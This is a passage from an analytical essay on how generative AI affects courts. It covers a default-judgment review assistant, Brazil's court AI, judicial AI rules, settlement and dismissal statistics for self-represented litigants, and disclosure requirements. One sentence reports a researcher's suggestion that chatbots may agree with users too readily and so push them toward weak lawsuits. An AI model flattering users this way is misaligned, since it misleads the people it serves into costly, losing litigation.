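| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
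| Valid sworn statement | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Request doesn't exceed the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

On average, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and errors fell by nearly half. The average time per requirement fell by 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%. The assistant helped most when students would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact.

The accuracy gain looks less impressive for the worst defects. The test included 11 reviews of cases that the court should have rejected outright. Students working alone caught eight, and those with the assistant caught nine. The assistant did more to prevent false alarms, cutting the share of sound cases that students wrongly rejected on these grounds from 18% to 9%. It also helped them catch 17 of 18 inflated requests, up from 11.

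Court staff have had the opposite problem from the students, approving nearly everything, so an assistant that points out defects might help them more than these results suggest. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and a newer model would probably do better.

The time saving may be smaller in practice. The students took about 5.8 minutes per case without the assistant and 4.3 minutes with it, while court staff already take only four minutes. If staff can't work any faster than that, the assistant might make their reviews more accurate but no shorter. Reviewing 30,000 requests at four minutes each takes 2,000 hours a year, so even a 26% saving would free only about 520 hours, less than a third of one attorney's working year.

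### How far a 26% saving goes

If 26% faster means 26% less time per file, the same staff could handle 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as many files. But self-represented docket entries per federal court rose to 2.58 times their old level, so a court with that saving would still need 1.9 times its old staff hours. To manage with its old staff hours, it would need to cut the time per entry by 61%.

That comparison is rough, and in some ways it overstates the problem. The 2.58 figure comes from the highest quarter in the series and covers only self-represented cases. Docket entries in all federal cases rose by roughly 43%, and a 30% time saving would offset that increase.

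The more serious fault makes AI look too helpful. Worledge and colleagues tested a checklist on one kind of state case in which nobody argued back, and a court can't expect the same saving on all its work. If the tool speeds up only part of the work, the gain in capacity is:

**Capacity = 1 / (1 − share of work affected × time saved on that work)**

| Share of staff time the tool affects | Overall time saved | Capacity |
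|---|---|---|
| All | 26% | 1.35 times |
| Half | 13% | 1.15 times |
| A quarter | 6.5% | 1.07 times |

Much of the federal work probably doesn't suit a checklist. Software can look for a date of last payment, but deciding whether a complaint states a plausible civil rights claim takes judgment. No comparable trial of AI seems to have been published for screening complaints from self-represented litigants, where courts most need one.

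Courts could also use AI to reduce the number of papers they receive. Karin Schwartz, a California judge, argues in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (Schwartz, 2026) that lawyers should have tools that find missing elements in a complaint, or missing documents in a default request, before they file. That would save the court from reviewing the same package two or three times. But a tool that repairs complaints would also help weak cases, and some of them would then need a full ruling instead of ending at screening.

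Good tools may also take years to spread. The United States has about 14,000 local court jurisdictions without standard technology, which makes it hard to sell one product to many of them, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts*.

### Brazil's 83.8 million cases

Brazil has used automated sorting on a much larger scale. Its courts had about 83.8 million pending cases in 2023, and the average judge closes more than 2,000 a year, according to *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025). American district courts get about 448 new civil cases per judgeship. Ferrari, a federal judge in Brazil, helped write the country's rules on judicial AI.

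Brazil's Supreme Court introduced a system called VICTOR in 2019. The court takes certain appeals only if they raise an issue of general importance, and VICTOR checks whether an appeal matches one of 28 issues the court has already recognized. It can also return "inconclusive", and a civil servant makes the final decision in every case. At the country's highest court for non-constitutional matters, a system called Athos groups appeals that raise the same legal question so that the court can settle them with one binding decision. Several courts have since added generative tools that summarize files and draft rulings.

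Grouping cases can save far more work than reading them faster, because one decision can settle thousands of them if they are alike. The immigration petitions that filled Vermont's federal court might have been suitable for grouping, since nearly all were about the same kind of delay. Most self-represented civil rights cases depend on their own facts, so an American court would have less to group.

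There is little sign that AI has solved Brazil's backlog. Athos contributed to 40% of the new recurring legal questions that its court recognized in 2020 and 2021, but that figure measures its use rather than any time saved. The 83.8 million cases were still pending four years after VICTOR was introduced. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts' administration, later reported about 80.6 million at the end of 2024. But that year it told courts to close small, inactive tax-collection cases, which make up a large part of the backlog, so the drop is weak evidence that AI helped.

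Sorting may still have kept the backlog from growing faster. Without similar courts that lacked the tools, nobody can say by how much.

### Rules for judges

The federal courts' interim guidance on AI dates from July 31, 2025, and doesn't appear to have changed. The courts have never published it, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. Its "suggestions", as the letter calls them, caution judges against delegating decisions to AI and recommend that they independently verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose that they used it.

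In September 2026, Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the courts' AI task force, said more recommendations could come within the next year, according to InternetUA. The task force has identified over 60 issues and made 30 recommendations, including the 2025 guidance.

Until then, policy varies by judge. In the survey of 112 federal judges, about 20% formally banned AI in their chambers, another 18% discouraged it, and nearly a quarter had no policy. Thomsen reports in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* that 61.1% said they hadn't been offered training or didn't know whether they had. Of those offered training, 73.8% attended.

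State rules differ too. California lets each court ban generative AI or allow it with restrictions, as California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025) explains, and the state's model policy covers judges only when they aren't deciding cases. Most of California's 58 trial courts have allowed it, according to California Courts' *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (2026). New York requires initial training for all judges and staff and limits them to approved products, which include the free version of ChatGPT but not the paid one, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*.

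Brazil's 2025 rules are binding and much stricter. A judge can't ask AI how to decide a case, and a person must review any AI-written text before it goes into a ruling. AI output must also be explainable and open to challenge. Courts must register every tool on a national platform and audit the riskiest ones. The American approach makes it easier for courts to experiment, but a litigant may have no way to find out that AI helped write a ruling.

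Ho and Martin propose that the federal courts run a secure "playground" where judges can compare AI models, starting with public records. This would let judges learn where the tools fail before relying on them in a real case. Stanford's version serves nearly 40,000 people with a few staff and tens of thousands of dollars a month in model costs.

### When the court makes the mistake

In October 2025, two federal judges, in Mississippi and New Jersey, acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders with serious errors. One order attributed invented quotations to the defendants and cited cases as denying motions to dismiss when the courts had granted them. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) reports that both judges said the drafts had skipped their usual review. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* describes a Georgia case in which an appeals court overturned a divorce decree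 because the trial judge's order relied on fake cases. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, told the magazine that judges' mistakes become law, whereas lawyers are sanctioned for theirs.

A judge can also pass on an error without using AI. In March 2026, a California appeals court criticized a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had submitted. Campos, the San Diego judge, described the case, *Campos v. Munoz*, at a Stanford conference that Saxena covered. She took it as a warning that judges can face discipline for signing AI-generated work without checking it.

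That standard is fair but hard to meet by hand. Spending ten minutes checking citations in each of 130 cases would take almost 22 hours, though many cases won't have any. An automated lookup before the file reaches the judge would at least catch invented citations.

Rules that require human review assume that reviewers will notice when the tool is wrong. In the Stanford study, students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students working alone avoided. They averaged only about one percentage point better than the assistant alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They also knew they were in a study and worked for just one evening. Staff who see the tool get it right for months may check less carefully. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court that should help show whether this happens. A court could also test its reviewers by slipping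 in files with known defects.

Summaries are harder to check than checklists because the reader can't see what is missing. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 to analyze a federal agency's response to 88,800 public comments. The model produced a well-cited memo in 18 minutes, but it had read only the top ten results of each search. A judge who saw only the memo might have assumed it covered everything.

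Errors are likely to do the most harm to people without lawyers. Litigants pointed out the mistakes in the Mississippi and New Jersey orders, but a person who has defaulted in a debt case isn't there to object. Schwartz also warns that a mistake in a court-wide tool would repeat far more consistently than one judge's mistake. If a tool misread a rule in 2% of the Los Angeles requests, it would get up to 600 cases a year wrong in the same way.

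But hurried review already harms people without lawyers. If the 4% rate from the audit holds for 30,000 requests, the Los Angeles court wrongly grants about 1,200 default judgments a year. A consistent error is also easier to fix once someone finds it, because the court can search for every case it affected. The assistant's accuracy was almost the same when the researchers changed defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender, though they didn't test other clues, such as addresses.

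How the court uses the tool's output also matters. Jeffrey Sutton, a judge on the Sixth Circuit, says the court's filing checker tells the clerk's office what is wrong with a document so that the person can correct and refile it, but doesn't reject appeals. A rejection with no explanation would be much worse for someone without a lawyer, who might not know what to fix and could miss a deadline while finding out. Schwartz thinks a court should be able to see what a tool reviewed, which rule it applied and why it flagged a problem. The person whose filing was flagged needs the same information, preferably in plain language.

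## Who gains from cheaper litigation

Low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that seriously affect them, according to *The Justice Gap* (2022), a report by the Legal Services Corporation, which Congress funds to pay for legal aid. Supporters of AI-assisted self-representation have good reason to cite this figure. More people now go to federal court without a lawyer, and more of them settle. But nobody has shown that AI improves their chances in court, and many of the people who most need help are defendants, who have shown little sign of benefiting.

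### What the 92% figure counts

The research organization NORC surveyed more than 5,000 adults for the corporation. People counted as "low-income" if their household income was at or below 125% of the federal poverty line. NORC gave people a long list of problems, such as a threatened eviction or a dispute over medical bills, and asked which they had faced in the past year. It also asked how badly each problem had affected them and whether they had received legal help.

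The 92% is a share of problems, not of people or lawsuits. Respondents judged for themselves whether they had received enough help, and nobody checked whether the law offered a solution. A letter or a phone call could probably resolve many of these problems. The figure shows a large unmet need for advice but doesn't measure how many good lawsuits went unfiled.

For most of the problems in the survey, people hadn't looked for legal help. A chatbot might make the biggest difference in these cases, by pointing out that the problem is a legal one. The survey predates ChatGPT, so anyone repeating it would have to decide whether a chatbot's advice counts as legal help.

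Most of the new federal plaintiffs don't seem to be the people the corporation is worried about, since about three-quarters of the growth came from plaintiffs without fee waivers. AI drafting may reach more women. Cohen-Sasson found that women, judging by names, filed 19.7% of AI-flagged complaints and 15.0% of the others, but that difference could be chance.

### More settlements and more dismissals

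Self-represented cases that finish within 180 days end in much the same ways as they did before AI, but there are about twice as many of them. The table uses figures from Shah and Levy. Its counts of clear wins and losses are rough because they are each outcome's share multiplied by the total number of finished cases.

| Result | Share before AI | Share since | Cases per quarter before AI | Cases per quarter by mid-2025 |
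|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | 60% | 63% | About 1,200 | Over 2,500 |
| Settled | 20% | 23% | About 390 | Over 900 |
| Clear loss | 19% | 13% | About 380 | About 520 |
| Clear win | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 20 | About 40 at most |

Settlements rose by about 510 a quarter. They would have risen by about 390 even if the share of cases that settled hadn't changed, so roughly three-quarters of the increase comes from the larger number of cases. Dismissals by judges rose by about 1,300, or two to three for every additional settlement.

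Georgetown Law argues that the fall in losses and the rise in settlements deserve more attention, because these cases are harder to call a burden if people are doing better in them. But while losses fell by six points, dismissals, which are usually no better for the plaintiff, rose by three. Together they fell from 79% to 76%, a small improvement at most.

It is also hard to know what a settlement is worth, because these figures don't include the amounts. A company may settle a bad case simply because fighting it costs more. If it cares only about the cost of this one case, the most it should pay is:

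**Highest sensible settlement = chance of losing × amount at stake + cost of defending the case**

Suppose the man with the wrong debt on his credit report sues for $1,500 and has a 5% chance of winning. His claim is worth $75 on average. If the bureau expects to spend $15,000 on lawyers, it would save money by settling for anything less than $15,075. Companies often refuse such deals because they don't want to attract more lawsuits, but the formula shows how a chatbot could increase settlements just by making cases more expensive to defend, without improving anyone's case.

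A lawsuit can also succeed even though it is dismissed. If the immigration agency decided a Vermont applicant's case after being sued, the judge had nothing left to rule on, and the lawsuit could be dismissed without a recorded win.

### How AI-flagged complaints fare

Cohen-Sasson's results look worse for AI. In civil rights and other statutory cases that began without a court form, judges dismissed 61.1% of the finished AI-flagged cases and 53.6% of the others. These figures exclude settlements and cases that plaintiffs dropped. Most of the gap is in a leftover category called "other dismissal", so it is hard to tell what went wrong.

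Plaintiffs with flagged complaints didn't win more often either. Among cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side, plaintiffs won 3 of the 47 flagged cases (6.4%) and 28 of the 333 others (8.4%). One more win in a flagged case would have closed the gap, so there are too few cases to show whether AI helps or hurts.

The higher dismissal rate is consistent with Shah and Levy's stable mix of outcomes. Only 17.5% of Cohen-Sasson's finished cases were flagged, so a dismissal rate 7.5 percentage points higher among flagged cases would raise the overall rate by about 1.3 points. Shah and Levy found a rise of three points.

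Unfinished cases affect the two studies differently. Suppose that out of 100 cases, 40 are dismissed and 20 settle within six months, while another 10 are dismissed and 30 settle later. The final dismissal rate is 50%, but counting only the cases finished by six months gives 40 out of 60, or 67%. AI-flagged complaints tend to be newer, so some of Cohen-Sasson's gap probably comes from this effect. Shah and Levy avoid it by tracking every case for the same 180 days, but they learn only about cases that end within that time, roughly a third of the total by their own counts, and the strongest cases may well take longer.

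Selection is a harder problem, because the people who sue have changed. Suppose 100 people would have sued without AI and 40 of them would have got something. With AI, 45 of them do. AI also brings in 80 people with weaker claims, and 27 of them get something. The success rate is still 40% (72 out of 180), even though AI helped the first group and gave 27 others a remedy they would not have sought. The rate could also stay at 40% if AI improved no one's chances and only brought in new cases as strong as the old ones.

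Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots may also persuade people to file weak cases by agreeing with them too readily. The comparison also sorts filings by writing style, so a careful person who used AI to organize the facts and then rewrote the draft probably ended up in the unflagged group, while someone who pasted in the first answer probably got flagged. The higher dismissal rate may therefore reflect careless use more than AI itself.

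### Filing a case and getting a remedy

Cohen-Sasson describes the result as access to drafting without comparable access to legal remedies. A plaintiff who has filed a complaint still has to properly deliver it to the defendant, answer motions, gather evidence and decide what settlement to accept. "Not all of it is just drafting text," Levy told the journalist Kim (2026) in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*.

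Chatbots can do harm at each of these stages. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told Kim about a plaintiff who had slipped and fallen in a store and wanted $700,000, far more than the case was worth. When Goddard asked whether the number came from ChatGPT, the plaintiff mumbled, "Well ..." Goddard explained the law and suggested a lower amount. Without that kind of correction, a plaintiff who overestimates a case might turn down a fair offer and end up with nothing.

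Some of these errors come from what people tell the chatbot. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers describe their problems very differently than lawyers would, and that their descriptions resemble the kinds of input AI models handle poorly. A model that does well on a legal exam can therefore still give bad advice to someone who leaves out a date that decides the case.

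Reddit users report much better results. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined their posts about AI legal help and, where the result was clear, found about 20 good outcomes for every bad one. People who win are probably more likely to post about it, and nobody checked the stories. One user nearly failed to serve a defendant after relying on a court address that AI had made up.

Comparing types of dispute is more informative. Users reported success in 50.0% of disputes where neither side had a lawyer, but only 25.8% of those where the opponent had one. If AI had made up for the lack of a lawyer, the two rates should be closer. This comparison is also imperfect, because opponents with lawyers may have had stronger cases or more at stake. But 44.4% of the disputes were with companies or institutions, which can usually afford lawyers.

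### Whether a hearing is worth having if you lose

Some scholars think court access has value even for people who lose. Cohen-Sasson draws on research into procedural justice, which finds that people care whether an authority listened to them and treated them fairly, as well as about the result. On this view, someone whose claim a judge considered and rejected is better off than someone who could never get one to hear it. A democracy also has reasons to let people challenge a company or an official publicly, even when the challenge fails.

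I find this convincing for people who get a real hearing, but many don't.

A plaintiff whose complaint fails at screening may get only a short written order and never speak to a judge. Losing can also leave a plaintiff worse off, because they usually can't bring the same claim again after a final ruling on its merits. A tenant with a good claim and a badly argued complaint might have done better to wait for a legal aid lawyer. The defendant also has to pay to defend the case, whether or not being heard makes the plaintiff feel better.

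If twice as many people sue and the success rate stays the same, about twice as many will get something, even if AI doesn't improve any of their cases. Shah and Levy's settlement figures fit this.

### What judges and litigants have seen

Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told Kim that she is seeing "better-drafted pleadings" from people without lawyers. She gets through AI-drafted motions faster than ones litigants wrote themselves, although she has to watch for invented cases. She can probably do more to help when she understands an argument better. Litigants used to mumble when she asked why they wanted a piece of evidence, but some now rehearse with a chatbot and answer confidently.

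This can be true even if polished complaints take longer to screen, as the evidence suggests, because Braswell is comparing clear prose with handwriting that can be nearly unreadable, while a staff attorney may be comparing ten clear pages with thirty. Even if each filing is quicker to read, self-represented cases have 38% more early docket entries than before AI, so the average time per entry would have to fall by about 28% to keep the work per case the same.

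Amr Abouelmagd and his ex-wife fought their custody case without lawyers, from a federal court in Brooklyn to the U.S. Supreme Court. He relied on friends, court clerks and ChatGPT, which helped him write his many motions and objections. In December 2025, Justice Sonia Sotomayor issued an order in his favor. The order looked like the Court's routine denials of long-shot emergency requests, which are little evidence of the quality of either side's papers. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) therefore goes too far when it suggests that the order indirectly validated ChatGPT as a legal adviser. The case does show that a person can use a chatbot to keep up with years of procedure, at least against someone who also has no lawyer.

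AI can also work alongside a person. According to the website Live in the Future, a woman in London recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business in May 2026 after paying £400 to Garfield AI, a regulated law firm that uses AI. Her opponent had hired a solicitor and a barrister. Dominic Li argued her case at the three-hour trial, which a chatbot can't do.

Nobody knows how common such wins are. Charlotin's database tracks court decisions about invented citations, but Bloomberg Government points out that no similar database tracks people who used AI and won. When a brief is accurate, neither the judge nor, in most cases, the winning litigant has a reason to bring up AI.

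### Trials of help for people without lawyers

A randomized trial could avoid these problems by giving AI help to some litigants but not others and comparing their outcomes. No such trial seems to have reported results from a real court.

The closest large project is in Los Angeles. Nearly 92% of landlords in eviction cases there had lawyers in 2023, compared with about 14% of tenants, according to Stanford Report's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*. David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor whose team redesigned the court's notice to tenants, says in Stanford Law School's *Justice for All* that the old notice was "text heavy and hard to understand".

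*Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026) describes a registered trial of a new notice to tenants facing eviction, covering 20,000 cases. The last digit of the case number determines what the tenant receives. Some get the old notice and others the new one, with or without links for reading the case documents and filing an answer online. Half also get text-message reminders. About 40% of tenants who get the old notice file an answer, and the trial is large enough to detect an increase of about three percentage points with the new one.

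Bernal and Caspi will also measure whether the court orders an eviction, which should show whether answering helps tenants keep their homes. The notices and messages were due to go out until the end of September 2026, and no results seem to be available yet. None of these changes depends on AI. The Stanford team plans to test its AI referral tool separately, along with an online system for settling disputes.

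In an Arizona trial, researchers sent tenants facing eviction a link to a website where they could look up their case, explore defenses and automatically fill in an answer. The link made no difference to attendance or outcomes overall, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025), but it seems to have made things worse for some groups. Hispanic tenants became more likely to receive an order to leave, and corporate landlords became less likely to drop their cases.

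The researchers think some tenants who would have paid the rent or settled decided to fight instead, provoking their landlords without having enough help to win. Corporate landlords often use eviction cases to collect rent, so a tenant who pays can frequently stay. The results for particular groups are weaker evidence than the overall result, because researchers who check enough groups will find some differences by chance. But a chatbot that encourages people to fight could plausibly cause the same harm.

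Human lawyers have done better, though not everywhere. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (2024), an online reissue of a 2001 article, describes an experiment in New York City's Housing Court, which entered final judgments against 22% of tenants with lawyers and 51% of those without. The article attributes the difference to the lawyers, regardless of the merits of the cases.

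*Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) found that giving tenants in Memphis a lawyer cut eviction judgments within 180 days by 23 percentage points, or 37%, which implies a fall from about 62% to 39%. After an emergency rent program ended, the effect shrank by about three-quarters, to roughly six points, which could have been chance. Much of the lawyers' value seems to have come from connecting tenants to help with the rent. A chatbot that tells tenants about rent programs can't help much where there are none.

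In a Massachusetts housing court, tenants offered full representation were no more likely to keep their homes than those offered limited help from a lawyer, according to J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials. A housing specialist led the mediation sessions forcefully and the judge encouraged settlement, so full representation may have had little to add. This is the most encouraging result for AI because it suggests that partial help can sometimes be enough, although even the limited help in this case came from a lawyer.

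A chatbot can answer follow-up questions and adapt a document to the person's facts, which the Arizona website couldn't do, but it can't negotiate with a landlord in a hallway as a lawyer can. We therefore can't infer from the earlier trials how well a chatbot would work. They do suggest that a chatbot trial should measure whether people keep their homes or money, since a chatbot could easily produce more paperwork without affecting either.

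### What opponents pay

American defendants usually pay their own lawyers even when they win, so lawsuits that are cheaper to file can still cost them a lot. Kristin White, a partner at the employer-side firm Fisher Phillips, told Bloomberg Government that defending a case against a self-represented plaintiff can cost 10% to 15% more than a typical employment claim. These plaintiffs demand larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over evidence.

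For employers, the number of cases probably matters more than the extra cost of each. Fisher Phillips found that self-represented employment lawsuits rose by 49% in 2025. Suppose an employer faces ten ordinary claims at $50,000 each, then gets five more from people without lawyers at $56,000 each. Its bill rises by $280,000, but only $30,000 of that comes from the higher cost per case.

A few litigants cost their opponents far more than average. One man sued over the rights to single-character web addresses such as "a.com", and kept citing fake cases after apologizing for them. The defendants' lawyers asked for more than $210,000 for the time they had spent on the fake citations and the rest of his bad-faith litigation. In December 2025 the judge awarded them just over $66,000. The man then appealed with a 456-page opening brief, most of it motions he had already filed in the trial court.

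A settlement may not end a company's legal expenses either. Graciela Dela Torre settled with her insurer, Nippon Life, then tried to reopen the case, filing about four dozen documents in just over a year (Bayles, 2026, *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*). Companies settle partly to end a dispute, so they will offer less if plaintiffs can cheaply reopen it.

Most of these accounts come from defense lawyers, who have an interest in making the cases sound difficult. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), written by someone who worked at a Minneapolis defense firm, describes filings that look professional but rely on law that doesn't apply. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of legal bills before and after ChatGPT.

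Companies also deserve some of the new expense. If a credit bureau did ignore the man's letters, its legal bill results from its own mistake, and it used to avoid that bill because he couldn't write a complaint. Companies may become more careful if more people can sue them. But a company pays about as much to defeat a bad claim as a good one, so its legal bills alone give it little reason to behave better.

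Shah and Levy worry most about government agencies, which can't easily hire more lawyers as lawsuits increase. They say the largest growth was in civil rights, immigration and benefits cases, which are often against federal defendants. Cohen-Sasson's figures support this only for civil rights, since the self-represented share fell in immigration and Social Security cases, and many civil rights suits are against local officials or private employers, not federal defendants. But when a public body is the defendant, taxpayers pay for both the court and the defense.

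### People who are sued without a lawyer

If AI were helping defendants as much as plaintiffs, more defendants should be representing themselves in federal court. But by Shah and Levy's counts, cases with a self-represented defendant fell about 8%, from 5,425 a year to 4,977. That total includes cases in which neither side had a lawyer, which rose from 775 to 1,081, and cases in which only the defendant lacked one, which fell.

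A defendant who ignores a lawsuit doesn't appear in that count. If chatbots had persuaded many such defendants to respond, the count should have gone up. But companies may have sued fewer individuals in federal court, and Shah and Levy's figures don't separate the two effects.

Most defendants without lawyers are in state court. State courts receive about 20 million civil cases a year, and in roughly three-quarters of them at least one side has no lawyer, according to Stanford Report. In debt cases, the company nearly always has a lawyer and the person it sues rarely does.

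Plaintiffs have a built-in advantage over defendants. A plaintiff chooses when to sue and can spend weeks preparing with a chatbot first, while a defendant has a short deadline and may not understand the notice or may never have received it. AI can explain a notice and draft an answer in minutes, but this only helps defendants who know they have been sued.

### What courts did when companies filed in bulk

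Courts have already been through one large increase in cheap lawsuits. The Pew Charitable Trusts estimated in *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) that debt cases rose from under 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, or from one in nine civil cases to one in four. Debt buyers could sue thousands of people with nearly identical complaints. Where data were available, more than 70% of debt cases ended in default judgments.

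The usual controls hardly constrained these companies. They paid the filing fee, so they didn't face the screening that comes with a fee waiver. Few defendants appeared in court to ask for dismissal or point out a false statement. And a court can't easily call a company vexatious if it wins most of its cases, however many it files.

Courts coped largely by spending very little time on each case. Laws like California's, which make debt buyers document what they are owed, work only if somebody checks the documents. In the random sample that Worledge and colleagues audited, the Los Angeles court approved even the defective requests. Courts can evidently handle many filings when nobody contests them, but some defendants lose cases they might have won.

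That arrangement would take much more court time if AI helped defendants respond. The Los Angeles staff spend about 2,000 hours a year reviewing up to 30,000 default requests. Suppose 10% of those defendants answered instead, and each contested case took two hours of court time. The court would save 200 hours of default reviews but spend 6,000 hours on contested cases, for a total of 7,800. Some companies would drop cases they couldn't prove, which would reduce the total. The rest of the added work would be deciding cases that the court now barely examines, which would be hard to call an abuse of the system.

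AI could also make it worthwhile to sue over smaller debts. Suppose a company wins 70% of its cases by default, collects 40% of what it wins, and gets nothing from the other cases. It then recovers an average of 28 cents for each dollar it sues over. If a lawsuit costs $200 to file and $100 to prepare, the company breaks even on a debt of about $1,070. If AI cuts the preparation cost to $10, it breaks even at $750. Even if preparation were free, it would need a debt of about $714 to cover the filing fee.

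There is little direct evidence of how widely debt collectors use AI. Georgetown Law points to state-court studies of the practice but gives no figures. Debt buyers were mass-producing complaints from templates long before ChatGPT, so they may save less on drafting than a person writing a first complaint. They might gain more from using AI to match account records or reply to the few defendants who answer. A filing fee should restrain them more than it restrains many individuals, because they pay it on every case and can't claim to be too poor to pay.

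## New rules, higher thresholds and liability for chatbot makers

Courts and legislatures can also respond to AI-generated filings by changing the rules of litigation or by requiring chatbot makers to pay some of the resulting costs. So far, courts have mostly added rules about disclosing AI use, which are easy to write but don't reduce the number of filings. The most ambitious attempt to make an AI company pay is an insurer's lawsuit against OpenAI, which was still pending in October 2026.

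### Courts as thermostats

Arbel argues that when cases pile up, judges and legislators tighten rules until the workload is manageable again. Some of these rules are procedural, like the 1996 restrictions on prisoners' lawsuits, but others affect who wins.

In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what employees must prove when they say an employer punished them for complaining about discrimination. Suppose a hospital fires a nurse partly because she complained and partly because she was often late. The Court rejected a test that would have required her to show only that the complaint was one of the reasons. Instead, she must show that the hospital would not have fired her without it. The Court reasoned in part that an easier test could encourage frivolous claims that would "siphon resources" from employers, agencies and courts,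 but the harder test applies to all claims of this kind, including the nurse's.

The plausibility standard from *Twombly* and *Iqbal* is another of Arbel's examples. The Court worried about the cost of exchanging evidence in large cases. Yet the research Arbel cites found little effect on filing except among people without lawyers, who also had more of their cases dismissed.

Arbel fears that people who can finally afford to sue will find their rights have shrunk. Tightening the rules may also work less well than it used to, because many of them deter people by demanding more effort, and AI supplies that effort. Courts might then have to keep tightening them.

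### Five responses

Tightening is the first of five responses that Arbel considers, and seems the most likely. The second is to wait, since courts absorbed earlier technology such as the legal database LexisNexis without much disruption, but Arbel thinks they should test AI tools before they are desperate for them. The third is to ban AI filings or make people label them. Arbel considers a ban unfair and labeling hopeless.

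The fourth is to give the courts a lot more money. The federal courts' budget is about $9.4 billion a year, and civil legal aid gets about $2.7 billion. Even giving all of the legal aid money to the federal courts would raise their budget by only 29%, while Arbel thinks litigation could plausibly double.

For now, though, a modest budget increase could pay for much of the added work. On the assumptions used earlier, screening the extra self-represented cases of fiscal 2025 would take roughly 20 to 100 more staff attorneys. If each cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $4 million to $20 million, or at most 0.2% of the budget. Judges would still have to rule on the cases that survived screening.

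Arbel prefers the fifth response, which is to build AI into the courts' own work. The Los Angeles default-judgment study suggests this can help, but not enough to offset a doubling of cases.

### Whether courts are tightening

Some recent decisions fit the thermostat theory. A Florida appeals panel threatened to bar a woman from filing without a lawyer after reading one bad brief. In British Columbia, Justice Griffin wrote that judges won't always have time to explain why an AI-generated argument is baseless.

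The formal rules have barely changed, though. The federal filing fee rose by $6, which probably deterred almost nobody, and judges still apply the plausibility standard from 2009. Among self-represented cases that finish within 180 days, judges dismiss only a slightly larger share than they did before AI, and an influx of weaker cases could explain the increase.

Judges can also tighten access to the courts without announcing it. Arbel cites Bert Huang's finding that a rise in administrative cases can lead to "lightened scrutiny" of civil appeals, so a surge in one kind of case can affect litigants in another. District courts may now be giving each complaint less attention too, but nobody seems to have measured this.

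### Rules that require disclosure

Since September 3, 2024, a rule in the Northern District of Texas' *2024 Local Rules Amendments* (2024) has required anyone who prepares a brief with generative AI to disclose that on the first page, under a separate heading. The judge can then ask which parts the AI wrote.

The rule doesn't cover every AI-assisted filing, although the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes it that way. In December 2024 a federal judge in Dallas held that it applies to briefs and not to complaints, according to Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024). A man suing a credit union without a lawyer therefore couldn't have broken the rule by using AI to write his amended complaint, and his contract claim survived a motion to dismiss. Under this reading, the rule doesn't require litigants to disclose AI use in complaints,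 which court staff have to screen.

Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas asks lawyers to certify either that AI will draft no part of any filing or that a person will check whatever it drafts against print reporters or traditional legal databases. The form, titled *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, is worded for attorneys.

The Northern District of Georgia's *GA Northern District Rev Standing Order* (2025) covers people without lawyers too. Anyone who uses AI "in any capacity" to prepare a document must name the tool and certify under penalty of perjury that they have checked the document's accuracy and its use of "good and applicable law". Someone without legal training can check that a case exists but may be unable to tell whether it is still good law.

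Such requirements are common but far from universal. In December 2025, a tracker from the law firm Ropes & Gray had 190 entries that required disclosure or verification, five that prohibited AI and 479 that only suggested caution. New York's court system discourages disclosure requirements as a statewide policy, according to the R Street Institute. The think tank agrees with this policy because lawyers must already file accurate citations whatever software they use. It adds that keeping track of different judges' orders takes time.

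The best argument for a disclosure rule is that judges can easily enforce it. In *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025), Judge Ed Kinkeade sanctioned a lawyer for failing to disclose the use of AI in a response to a motion, not for fake citations (Bloomberg Government, *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use*, 2025). But the opposing side had already complained of "false AI analysis", so the rule helped the judge punish the lawyer after someone else had found a problem.

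There is little evidence that these rules prevent bad filings. The Eastern District of Texas has local rules that warn lawyers and self-represented litigants that AI can get facts and law wrong. But the court was seeing more filings with unchecked AI output, so it decided to amend its rule from December 1, 2025, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. The warning may have helped somewhat, since AI use was growing quickly, but it didn't solve the problem.

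### Why labels are weak

An AI-disclosure label depends first on the filer's honesty. Suppose 40 of 100 briefs use AI and five of those contain an invented case. Filers disclose AI use in 30 of the 40, including two of the five with an invented case. A judge who checks only the labeled briefs will miss the other three. Careless filers may be the least likely to disclose, since someone who doesn't check citations probably hasn't read the local disclosure rules.

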